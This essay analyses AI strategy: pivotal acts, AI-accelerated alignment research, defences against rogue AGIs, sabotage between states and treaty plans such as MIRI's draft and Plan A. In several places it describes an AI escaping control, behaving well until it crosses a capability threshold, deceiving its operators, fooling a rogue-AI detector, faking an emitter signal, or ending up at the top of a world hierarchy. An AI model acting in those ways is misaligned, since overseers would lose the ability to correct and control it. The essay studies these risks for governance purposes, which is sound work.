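In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that keeping everyone from building powerful AI would take international coordination of a kind that has often failed. But he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives humanity's survival. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment should therefore find even an unlikely treaty attractive, unless they are very sure that politics is hopeless. Christiano doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough about government to be that sure.

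### AI that speeds up alignment research

In 2021, Ngo suggested a different pivotal act, making progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than his own example, because an AI that solves alignment has to think in great detail about how to write AI code and about human psychology, both of which would help it escape control. He would rather use a superintelligence that thinks only about engineering.

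Ngo countered that an AI might become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky agreed that this might work if a single proof would save the world, for example if aliens promised an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. He thought a system with huge memory and deep search might find the proof without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. But he saw little overlap between that task and solving alignment.

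Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, after working with Claude. This partly supports Ngo, since a system can now help with mathematics that difficult without trying to take over the world. However, Claude is a general model, not one that only knows mathematics. The proof is also written in Lean, so a computer can check every step, whereas nobody has a program that can check whether a superintelligence is safe.

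It therefore matters how well people can check an AI's work. Yudkowsky argues in point 30 of his list that people can't check any AI output powerful enough to save the world. Christiano replies that in almost every field of research, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. He also expects AI to propose ideas, find flaws and suggest repairs well before it can double the speed of AI research. He therefore expects it to be useful for alignment before it is catastrophically dangerous. A commenter on lc's post accepts that people could eventually understand a complicated design, but thinks it might take them months or years that they don't have.

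Commenters there also disagree about how much current models help. One says the models are good at software and AI research, where people might prefer them to be bad, but poor at the conceptual work that alignment needs. Another cites two published projects in automated safety research. In one, AI found better ways to attack language models, which developers can use to find weaknesses. The other automated research on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. This commenter thinks the published results are stronger than any comparable ones in capabilities research, partly because safety experiments often need less computing power, so an AI can try more of them. Someone replied that neither project is a central example of the work needed to align a superintelligence. The projects do show that AI can do some useful safety research while it is still controllable, but this is less than Ngo's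 proposal requires.

Shah expects alignment research and capabilities research to look very similar by the time AI can automate them, so a company willing to spend the computing power could speed up both. In Wiblin's account of the interview, Shah worries more about governance work, which needs different skills and is done by people who may not want to use AI.

For example, suppose (the numbers are invented) that at today's speed researchers need eight years to solve alignment and ten to build a dangerous AI, and that governments need six years to set up effective controls. Alignment and the controls are then both ready in time. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, alignment takes 1.6 years and the dangerous AI takes two. Alignment still comes first, but the controls still take six years, so they arrive four years too late. A method for building a safe AI would exist, but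 nobody could force a careless developer to use it. In that case, automated alignment research would not be a pivotal act, even though it succeeded.

### Emulated researchers and stronger defences

Yudkowsky's example of the fifty uploaded researchers doesn't refute point 7, even though people would do the thinking once the AI had built the equipment for emulating human brains. An AI that can build that equipment can already design technology far beyond anything people have built. Its makers keep it away from human psychology, which makes it less dangerous than an AI that solves alignment directly, but they still depend on having designed it well.

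A slower route might use weak AI. One of lc's commenters suggests using present-day systems to automate parts of the work towards emulation, such as marking out structures in brain images and correcting the results. This looks passively safe, but it counts against point 7 only if people finish the remaining work before anyone builds a dangerous AGI, and the commenter doesn't estimate how long that would take.

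Stronger defences would challenge point 6 instead. If the world could contain a misaligned AGI, nobody would need to prevent every developer from building one. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* recommends investing in this kind of resilience alongside alignment, because humanity's odds in a confrontation with AI are not fixed and resilience may be easier to make progress on.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes up this question in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* His series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* gives a reason to doubt that well-behaved AGIs could simply police the others. Byrnes argues that out-of-control AGIs would have "asymmetric advantages" over AGIs that obey the law and wait for their owners to agree. The out-of-control AGIs could steal resources, spread lies and cause wars or blackouts, and they wouldn't have to coordinate people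 who want different things.

Defence can still be useful despite the imbalance. The defenders may have far more computers, money and public support, and they can prepare before the attacker exists. But equal numbers of good and bad AGIs wouldn't mean equal strength, so someone who relies on defence has to say how large an advantage the defenders need and how they will keep it. If that requires watching every large computer in the world, the plan again includes preventing other people from building AGI.

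### Whether developers can keep the dangerous abilities out

Point 8 got more support from DeepMind's team than the points around it, but lc thinks it "just turned out to be wrong" in the way that matters. AI companies spend billions of dollars on training environments for particular kinds of task, and their models improve much faster at those tasks than at others. According to lc, a company could train a model to spot other models' misbehaviour without teaching it to take over the world.

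Yudkowsky had reasons for expecting the opposite. In a debate years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson had argued that AI would need separate training in many fields, but GPT-3, a language model from 2020, generalised across subjects even more than Yudkowsky had predicted. One of lc's critics reconciles the two observations by arguing that models of the same generation differ according to what their developers trained them on, but each new generation is better at nearly everything, so models that become good at software engineering also become good at law.

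If so, lc is right about small differences and Yudkowsky about large ones. A developer can make today's model somewhat better at reviewing transcripts without making it better at manipulation. It is much less clear that anyone could build an AI as far beyond people as a GPU-burner and keep its abilities narrow. Alignment research also requires some dangerous knowledge, because an AI that understands how to correct other AIs' goals knows a good deal about how to interfere with them.

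Point 9 then follows for any AI of that strength, and lc accepts it as close to a truism. One DeepMind respondent added that people will probably run AGIs that are unsafe even though they aren't doing anything pivotal. Developers who gave up on pivotal acts would therefore still face the problem of running a dangerous system safely as soon as they built one for any purpose.

Developers hope to approach this problem in small steps. The methods that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on the much later GPT-5.4, lc argues, because developers only have to handle the smaller step from each model to the next. A commenter objects that danger may not rise as smoothly as ability. Suppose an AI could take over once its ability passed 100 on some scale, and each new model gained four points. The step from 98 to 102 would be no larger than the one before it, but it would be the first where an alignment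 failure could be fatal.

Shah recognises that an AI that knows where the threshold lies could behave well until it has crossed it, so safety methods have to work on both sides. He doesn't count the good behaviour of current models as much evidence that the methods will do so, since the problems that first worried him arise with superhuman systems. He is reassured that researchers can study many of the underlying problems in advance, such as how to oversee a system whose reasoning people struggle to follow. He thinks an unexpected jump in ability between one model and the next is unlikely, although a model's tendency to misbehave can change a lot.

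Others expect a harder transition. Geoffrey Irving, who recruited for DeepMind's alignment teams alongside Shah in 2022 and has since co-founded the research organisation Resolution, told Tom Reed in June 2026 that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. Christiano, whose case against Yudkowsky relied on gradual progress, now predicts much faster gains in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research, according to 80,000 Hours. Progress could still be gradual, with each model only a little better than the last, but if new models arrive within weeks of each other, researchers will have little time to learn from one before they have to make the next one safe.

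### Pressure inside the winning project

Yudkowsky's uploading example suggests that if an AI performed the act and removed every competitor, the people in charge would have almost unlimited time. Thomas Cederborg disputes this in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*.

Cederborg makes the example as favourable as he can. A group of people keep improving a method for making themselves smarter, and test each new version on a quarter of the group. They build a limited AI that uploads them, keeps them sane and permanently removes any threat from outside. It also guarantees that any more powerful AI they build will pursue exactly the goal they choose. By majority vote, they can take away a member's right to vote or launch an AI that reorganises the world. They already have a popular proposal for that AI's goal and plan to study it at length.

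Then the newest and most capable members realise that the latest enhancement has changed their values. The others may vote to exclude them if they find out. The newest members can avoid this by getting the powerful AI launched before they lose their say in its design. They are probably persuasive, and they have a good argument for launching soon, because each further round of enhancement could produce someone with alien values. So the group may hurry even though nobody outside is racing it.

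Hurrying is dangerous if the proposed goal has a flaw that nobody has noticed. Cederborg's example is a real proposal in which an AI would act on a negotiated compromise between everyone's idealised wishes. The proposal gave extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, but nobody noticed this for years, although it was fairly well known. People clever enough to build the limited AI would not necessarily find such flaws. Cederborg compares them to engineers who can land someone on the Moon but may be bad at predicting how the project will affect society.

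The argument doesn't depend on enhanced humans. In a second scenario, ordinary voters control the limited AI and need a two-thirds majority to launch a more powerful one. If 70% of them favour a particular goal and their share is falling by one percentage point a year, they will lose that majority in a little over three years. Many of them might prefer a goal they haven't fully examined to one their opponents choose later.

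A commenter objected that an act which doesn't provide ample time isn't pivotal. Another replied that Cederborg's first scenario matches Arbital's uploading example, which counts as pivotal because an act can qualify by greatly improving the odds, even if it doesn't guarantee enough time. Cederborg doesn't show that internal pressure is likely, and every detail he adds makes his story less probable. But he needs only one credible story to show that removing competitors doesn't by itself guarantee time to think. The project could reduce the pressure by having the limited AI forbid any launch for a fixed period, so that no faction would gain by hurrying. Its members would have to agree to this at the start, before they knew which faction they would belong to.

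## Whether a single actor should aim at a pivotal act

An AI strong enough for a pivotal act and safe to run would still need somebody to direct it. Many people who discuss pivotal acts imagine that the first laboratory to build AGI would do this. Critch argued against this plan in two posts in 2022. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, from April, argues that a laboratory does harm merely by adopting the plan, long before it has an AGI to carry it out. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, from June, describes how many institutions might reach the same result together.

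Critch objects to one kind of pivotal act, in which a laboratory uses safe AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. He counts as force anything that violates private property or the norms of public communication, even if nobody gets hurt. The laboratory might wipe its competitors' data, send tiny robots to break their hardware, generate mass media campaigns to get them closed legally, or demonstrate a weapon and demand that they stop. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured such a plan, and more who joked about it in ways that could frighten anyone who didn't realise they were exaggerating.

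### Harm before the act

A laboratory with this plan has to hire people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch expects them to distrust other institutions, which will then stop wanting to work with them. He also expects trouble inside the laboratory as it grows, because its members will know each other less well, and a new colleague who voices an ordinary outside opinion may look like someone who will turn against the plan. Critch's second post adds a chief executive's worry that employees who would invade other companies for the greater good might also leave with a copy of the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against their employer.

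If the team obtains a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves. Critch thinks it would be hard to stop such a team from acting rashly.

Rival laboratories will also hear of the plan, because people change jobs and talk. They then have more reason to get to AGI first, because the winner will decide how everyone approaches safety. Their staff may also fear for their lives, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure them. Critch expects both reactions to make rivals take more risks.

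The plan therefore does harm whether or not the laboratory ever gets to act. In an invented example, a laboratory has a 5% chance of reaching a position where it could shut down its rivals, and doing so would raise humanity's chance of survival from 30% to 90%. That adds three percentage points to the overall chance. If rivals' fear of the plan lowers the chance of survival from 30% to 26% in the other 95% of cases, that subtracts 3.8 points, and humanity would be better off if the laboratory had never adopted the plan. But if the laboratory had a 20% chance of getting into position, the plan would add 12 points and subtract about three.

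Critch's case is therefore strongest against most laboratories, because they are unlikely to win. It rests on his judgement of how people behave, since he gives no example of a laboratory that planned a pivotal act. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to think they should aim at one. A laboratory could also avoid most of the harm of planning a pivotal act by deciding what to do only if it found itself far ahead. It would then have to improvise with extremely dangerous technology, but it would not have alarmed others for years beforehand.

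### A missing step in the argument for force

Critch had heard dozens of people make the same argument for such plans. They reasoned that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully. Even if the first group to build AGI makes it safe, they argued, another project will probably build an unsafe one if allowed to continue. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

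He accepts the two premises, except that he would say "the world allows" instead of "the group allows", and his objection is based on that change. The premises imply that somebody has to stop unsafe projects, but not that the laboratory has to do it or that it has to use AGI. Before it reaches AGI, a company will probably develop other abilities that surprise people. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

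In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. He mentions non-nuclear devices that could be deployed quickly and would disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, doing less damage to everything else than bombs would. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build such devices. An AGI that designs or carries out the attack might be deceptive, and its operators would be trusting it to invade other people's property.

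Many countries make a similar distinction when they let the police break down a door but don't let a shopkeeper break down a competitor's. The police can still make mistakes, but they answer to others, and competitors don't have to arm themselves against each other. No institution yet has this role for AI, so anyone who accepts Critch's distinction still has to explain how one could come to exist.

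### Pivotal outcomes and processes

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, but takes it as a reason not to concentrate so much power in one place. He still thinks humanity has to change course, and distinguishes that change from how people bring it about.

A pivotal outcome is a change in the world that moves humanity to a safe path, whoever brings it about. Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. If one institution imposed this system on the world, that would be a pivotal act. Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies shared the work, with some designing the emitters and others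 installing them in their own territory.

Critch admits that coordinating so many institutions is very difficult, and he doesn't predict success. But he thinks a pivotal process is safer than a pivotal act because it can change the world in pieces rather than all at once. He also thinks it is easier in two ways, because the people involved don't keep making others fear a plot to transform the world, and laboratories don't have to hire people who think like villains.

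The pieces do all have to be in place in time. If nine countries install the emitters and the tenth doesn't, a developer can move to the tenth. A process that takes 30 years helps little if someone can build an unsafe AGI in five. A laboratory acting alone might avoid both problems, which is why some people prefer that approach despite the harms Critch describes.

### The enforcement behind the example

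Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because Critch had left out the details. He asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AGIs would have to rewrite the world's software to achieve it. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He also asked whether they would use drones to kill political leaders who objected, and how anyone could be sure that this "world dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less scary until Critch made it less vague.

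Other commenters on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* doubted that the system would work. One with detailed knowledge of hardware pointed out that engineers can build computers that are practically impossible to hack. These machines run fixed code from read-only memory, accept very little input, and may compare results with identical machines. Another commenter replied that a detector of rogue AI can't be built this way, because it has to take in data from many unsafe computers and keep updating its software. A capable AI might fool the detector long enough to move to shielded computers, or fake the signal that an emitter had fired.

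The hardware commenter then asked what a rogue AI would look like from outside. Its behaviour might resemble that of criminals, an intelligence agency or security researchers testing a network. The commenter also believed that a non-nuclear pulse weapon needs an explosive charge, so a false alarm could amount to a missile strike. If the suspected AI were in Russia or China, the system might fire into a nuclear-armed country that had never agreed to it.

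Critch asked readers to assume that the immune system would make the world safe, so these technical doubts don't refute his distinction between acts and processes. Yudkowsky's questions matter more to that distinction. Critch says a process is easier because it alarms people less, but how much it alarms them depends on what they have to accept. Countries might readily agree to improve their network security but refuse to let foreigners monitor every computer. If the outcome requires both, much of the difficulty remains even when the work is shared. But Yudkowsky's own example is also only a placeholder, and he hasn't said who would govern after the GPUs burned.

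### How far institutions can be persuaded

One commenter on Critch's first post wrote, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Most people who talk about pivotal acts picture a world like the present one, in which they worry about extinction and most organisations don't. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't persuade it to care. The commenter thought these people disagreed with Critch because they were far more pessimistic about gathering evidence and convincing institutions to act on it, not because they were committing a fallacy.

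This seems to be the main point in dispute. Critch is right that his opponents' conclusion doesn't follow from their premises as stated. If they add that no institution will act in time, the case for acting themselves becomes much stronger, but they would still have to show that the attempt wouldn't make matters worse. The same commenter agreed with Critch about the dangers of advocating aggressive unilateral action. Another suspected that the libertarian background of some founders of AI safety had made the field too pessimistic about governments.

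Later events give some support to each side. Governments now take powerful AI seriously, as Critch hoped, but some have drawn a different conclusion from the evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that in 2024 an advisory commission to the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and quotes President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A demonstration of what AI can do may persuade officials that it is powerful without persuading them that it is dangerous to build, and they may then want to have it first.

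Another comment on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* suggests that technical and political ability can partly substitute for each other. Someone who could build an aligned, planet-sized computer in a basement wouldn't need anyone's cooperation, while a ruler who had already taken over the world wouldn't need an especially clever AI. The commenter considers both cases implausible and expects any realistic strategy to need some of both abilities. People with less political support need a more powerful AI, which is harder to align.

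Yudkowsky's claim about weak pivotal acts is therefore most plausible for a group that most of the world opposes or ignores. The commenter adds that a shock such as COVID-19 won't make political actors smarter but can change their priorities. Someone who had already met the regulators, built the vaccine factories and designed the trials could have won approval much faster. So even people who think governments are hopeless today have a reason to prepare measures that a frightened government could adopt.

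### Sabotage between states

Critch worried mainly about other laboratories' reactions, but states can do far more to stop a project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no major power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, first through covert operations and cyberattacks and, if necessary, through missile strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

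Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say a country with the only superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone else and perhaps even neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. Russia wouldn't rely on an American promise to use such a system peacefully. Rivals have the means to interfere as well as the motive, because large data centres are hard to hide, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja consider an attempt at total dominance to be the aggressive act and sabotage to be a form of self-defence.

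If they are right, a laboratory or government that openly aims to stop everyone else should expect an attack before it succeeds. Rivals may not know that its intentions are good, and they may attack even if they do, because the AI might escape its makers' control. An actor that meant only to upload some researchers would face the same risk, since a foreign intelligence agency couldn't easily tell that project from a bid for dominance.

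Critics doubt that sabotage would deter anyone. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual, and no single step clearly justifies a response. Data centres can also be moved or put underground. And China might not dare to carry out a threat of sabotage, because a cyberattack on data centres might provoke a nuclear response. The United States said in 2018 that it might consider such a response to sufficiently damaging cyberattacks.

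MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that sabotage usually delays a project rather than ending it, because developers can return to a copy of the model saved before the attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises, the two sides often sabotaged each other's projects and both kept making progress. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway, but say it would have to spend so much on protection that it would still slow down.

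The proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react. MIRI thinks it might happen too fast for that, and recommends drawing the line earlier, at the chips or the concentration of computing power that developers need. A fast recursion would suit someone attempting a unilateral pivotal act, because it might finish before anyone could interfere, but it would also leave them little time to check that their AI was safe.

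In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney quantifies the argument, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China is the rival.

| Step | Delaney's estimate | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the US has superintelligence | 70% | Its nuclear weapons might still protect it |
| If so, China's attacks delay US AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear escalation |
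| If so, the US backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | It may be able to continue in protected data centres |

Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it holds AI back in this way. The earlier steps are just as important to someone planning a pivotal act. Delaney's figures give a 42% chance of damaging attacks, and a 17% chance that they happen and the United States doesn't back down. These are one researcher's rough judgements, but even much lower numbers would be a serious objection to a plan that assumed rivals would do nothing.

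*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a formal case that deterrence is weaker for AGI than for nuclear weapons. In its nuclear model, a country strikes first only if the prize is worth at least

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* is the damage if that fails, and *I* is the cost of striking. If *π* is 50%, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, the prize has to be worth 102. Doubling the damage to 200 raises this to 202. Making a successful first strike less likely has an even larger effect, since with *π* at 10% and *D* at 100 the prize has to be worth 910.

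For the AGI race, the corresponding threshold doesn't depend on *D*. The model assumes that waiting does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because someone else will deploy an AGI anyway, so the damage is the same whether the developer waits or not. This explains why people can agree that a race may kill everyone and still want to win it. Both Critch and Hendrycks reject that assumption. Critch thinks that a laboratory with hostile plans makes others more reckless, so restraint would lower the risk. Sabotage is an attempt to make the assumption false by force, since a country that can disable a rival's project doesn't have to choose between racing and waiting to be overtaken.

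Sabotage might keep the peace for a while, but it is a poor substitute for Critch's pivotal process. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the balance is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves want the arrangement to last only until states can build something verifiable.

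### Power after a successful act

Burning the world's GPUs once would not end the danger, because people would build new ones. Whoever burned them would have to keep watching the factories and keep governments from retaliating. A laboratory that could do this indefinitely would in effect be an unelected world government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a decisive victory as a move from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. If the AI then escaped its makers' control, it would be at the top of that hierarchy.

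Nuclear weapons might prevent this outcome. LawAI, a research institute, argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race won't rule the world. If AGI does threaten deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve it, whoever is winning. The same dilemma applies to a pivotal act. Other states can resist a permanent ban on their AI projects if they keep the power to retaliate, and they have a strong motive to strike while they can if they are about to lose it.

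The leading country could try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might convince rivals that it wouldn't trample them, even if its AI systems would by default make that easy. Even a modest increase in rivals' confidence might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. Delaney doubts that a country can do much before it becomes dominant to bind itself afterwards, when the usual international pressure no longer works. The country could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without this safeguard. But a government may not want to constrain itself so firmly.

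Delaney also distinguishes winning from winning without losses. A country that could defeat every rival might still prefer to trade with them, particularly if war would distract it from very fast economic growth or leave its cities exposed to a few surviving warheads. This gives its rivals some protection, but it may not last, because the same growth would make them less useful and less dangerous every year.

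Sharing control through a pivotal process would reduce these dangers without removing them. Someone still has to decide which computers the emitters should destroy. If any one of five governments can veto a shutdown, each can protect a dangerous project on its own territory. If three of the five can order a shutdown, the other two have to accept in advance that foreigners may attack their data centres, and they might accept this if they feared AI more than they feared the other governments.

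## Stopping the race by agreement or spending a lead

By late 2026, most plans for surviving the arrival of superintelligence relied either on governments agreeing to stop or slow the race, or on a careful developer getting ahead and using the months before its rivals caught up to make its AI safe. Participants often call the second approach "burning the lead".

Both approaches appear in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. It recommends an international deal called Plan A and compares it with four alternatives, Plans B, C, D and S. One of its writers, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, identifies Plan S with a draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses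 the letters more loosely, calling any plan that works towards a global pause "Plan A" and everything else "Plan C".

Two other proposals don't fit the letters. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Geoffrey Irving defends a pause by a single company in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). To apply the pivotal-act test to any of these plans, a funder or official needs to know whom the plan would stop, how, for how long, and who would decide.

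| Plan | Whom it stops | For how long | By what means | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan S (MIRI's draft) | Every developer | Until they can go on safely | Limits on training, chip tracking, research bans | A coalition led by the US and China |
| Plan A | Every developer, short of superintelligence | Until 2040 | Open research, verification, threats to computing power | Governments, starting with the US and China |
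| Plan C | At first, only the careful companies | As long as their lead lasts | Their own restraint, then an aligned AI | Those companies |
| Amodei's pacing | Nobody, but leading developers slow down | Perhaps a year or two | Outside evaluators, waiting periods, laws | Companies, then governments |
| Irving's pause | The company that pauses | Until it sees whether others follow | Its own example | That company |

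### From an aligned AI to a treaty

In the conversations MIRI released in 2021, Yudkowsky was looking for a pivotal act that an aligned AI could carry out. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI put more hope in governments, and in 2025 it drafted a treaty that requires no advanced AI. This change is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument. If no weak pivotal act exists and nobody knows how to align a stronger AI, nobody can safely use AI for a pivotal act. Anyone who accepts both claims has to look for another way to stop careless developers, even one that is unlikely to work.

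Under MIRI's draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone could use to train an AI. The members wouldn't trust each other, so they would track AI chips and check what people used them for. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify.

Without the research ban, the limit on computation would become weaker every year. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed to train an equally capable AI by two thirds each year. After five years, a training run at the legal limit would produce an AI that would have needed 243 times as much computation when governments signed the treaty. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually the forbidden computers would be small enough to hide. But a research ban is harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because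 a few people with a new idea are less conspicuous than a large data centre.

In theory, the treaty does well on the pivotal-act test because it would restrain the developers who would ignore a new safety method, and its effect would be large enough to stand out. It would also be a pivotal process in Critch's sense, since many governments would share the work. MIRI's researchers think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but admit the political will doesn't exist.

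*rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) reports that MIRI launched a public campaign about extinction in November 2026, with a cinema video and outdoor advertising in New York. MIRI's chief executive said the public "never agreed to the risks" of superintelligence. rcc doubts the video will convince newcomers, because it doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would kill anyone. A commenter thought the campaign was fine, since plenty of people already distrust AI companies.

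In *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, international coordination to stop the race is only the first half of a plan. The second half is for humanity to build an aligned superintelligence safely. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research in which each step depends on the one before. If so, hiring more researchers wouldn't shorten it much, and a treaty that collapsed after five years would leave most of the work undone.

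### Open research and vulnerable data centres

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make their deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, companies would have built it in 2030. Developers have to make all their AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Governments also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can attack the other's computing power. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a similar situation arising from rivalry between states, but in Plan A it is part of the agreement.

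The AI Futures Project has two main reasons for preferring this to a race. First, it doesn't expect the winner to have much of a lead, or to slow down voluntarily to reduce the risk. Second, even if a company aligned its AI, a tiny group of people, or possibly one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. The AI would offer them options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. A company in this position could attempt a pivotal act. The AI Futures Project wants to let dozens of companies catch up so that no company gets into this position.

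MIRI's draft would ban dangerous research, whereas Plan A would let everyone see it. Openness should make cheating easier to notice, because inspectors who find secret work don't have to show that it was dangerous. But a secret project could use everything the honest ones publish, and governments couldn't take back that knowledge if they later decided that openness had been a mistake.

The two plans also differ in what would happen if they broke down. Tom Davidson criticises Plan A for adding "dry tinder", a large stock of computing power that developers are forbidden to use to make AI more capable but could quickly redirect if the rules collapsed. If the stock doubled every year from 2029 to 2039 (an invented rate), it would grow to about 1,000 times its original size. A race that started then could be much faster than the one the deal had prevented, and with dozens of companies at the frontier,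 nobody would have a lead to spend. Governments could reduce this danger by limiting the chips themselves, as in Plan S, but hidden chips would then matter more. A country with 100,000 secret chips would gain little if its rivals were legally using millions, but it might gain a great deal if they had dismantled theirs.

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation and doesn't predict that anyone will adopt it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that in the scenario America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and sometimes tries to thwart it. The scenario can therefore help readers judge whether a deal would survive foreign resistance, but it isn't evidence that an American government would want one.

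The scenario does provide detail. Its writers think most AI policy proposals fail "scenario scrutiny", an attempt to write a detailed and plausible story in which the proposal succeeds. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice to say exactly how a restricted AI would save the world, but a scenario can follow many institutions over many years and doesn't have to end in a single act. Larsen (2026) says in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked through any rival plan in nearly as much depth, and would like to see others try. A scenario like this is more useful for finding gaps in a plan than for estimating its chances of success.

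Another weakness is that the deal comes late. Even in the scenario it comes "only in the nick of time", and Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. Lifland now recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then aim for Plan A or Plan S. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would turn to Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing while trying to slow China down.

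### Keeping Plan C in reserve

Alexander wrote *Against SURA* in October 2026 about what to do if there is no deal. SURA, a term Alexander coined, stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". It is the view that companies worried about alignment should stop building advanced AI even if their competitors continue, that their worried employees should resign, and that worried countries should restrict AI even if others don't.

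Alexander doesn't prefer a race. In a later reply quoted by Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the companies most concerned with alignment second. The dispute is about how much of the second option to give up for a better chance at the first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarises Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) roughly as follows:

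1. The companies that take alignment seriously race to get as far ahead of the others as possible.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as they can.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up.

The third step of the pivotal-act test is to explain why a careless developer couldn't still build a catastrophic AI afterwards. Releasing an aligned AI doesn't by itself prevent this, because a competitor a week behind could still release an unaligned one. The aligned AI would have to defend the world against the unaligned one, persuade governments to stop it, or disable it. Supporters of Plan C could reasonably hope for any of these, but defence would have to be strong enough, governments would have to act within days, and disabling the unaligned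 AI would be a pivotal act by force.

Alexander's case for keeping the option open is mostly about probabilities. As Mowshowitz summarises it, a global pause probably won't happen, so Plan C worked in a large share of the futures in which humanity survives. Actions that help Plan A can hurt Plan C. For instance, if every employee who cared about alignment resigned, that might alarm politicians, but the companies would then race without those employees.

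If *a* is the chance of a global pause, and *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>C</sub> are the chances of survival with and without one, the overall chance of survival is

*P* = *a* *s*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *a*) *s*<sub>C</sub>.

Suppose *a* is 10%, *s*<sub>A</sub> is 80% and *s*<sub>C</sub> is 40%. Then *P* is 44%, of which Plan C contributes 36 percentage points. Now suppose a wave of resignations raises *a* to 15% but makes Plan C an eighth less likely to work, so that *s*<sub>C</sub> falls to 35%. *P* drops to about 42%, so Alexander is right to object. But if alignment in a race is nearly hopeless and *s*<sub>C</sub> starts at only 10%, the same resignations raise *P* from 17% to about 19%.

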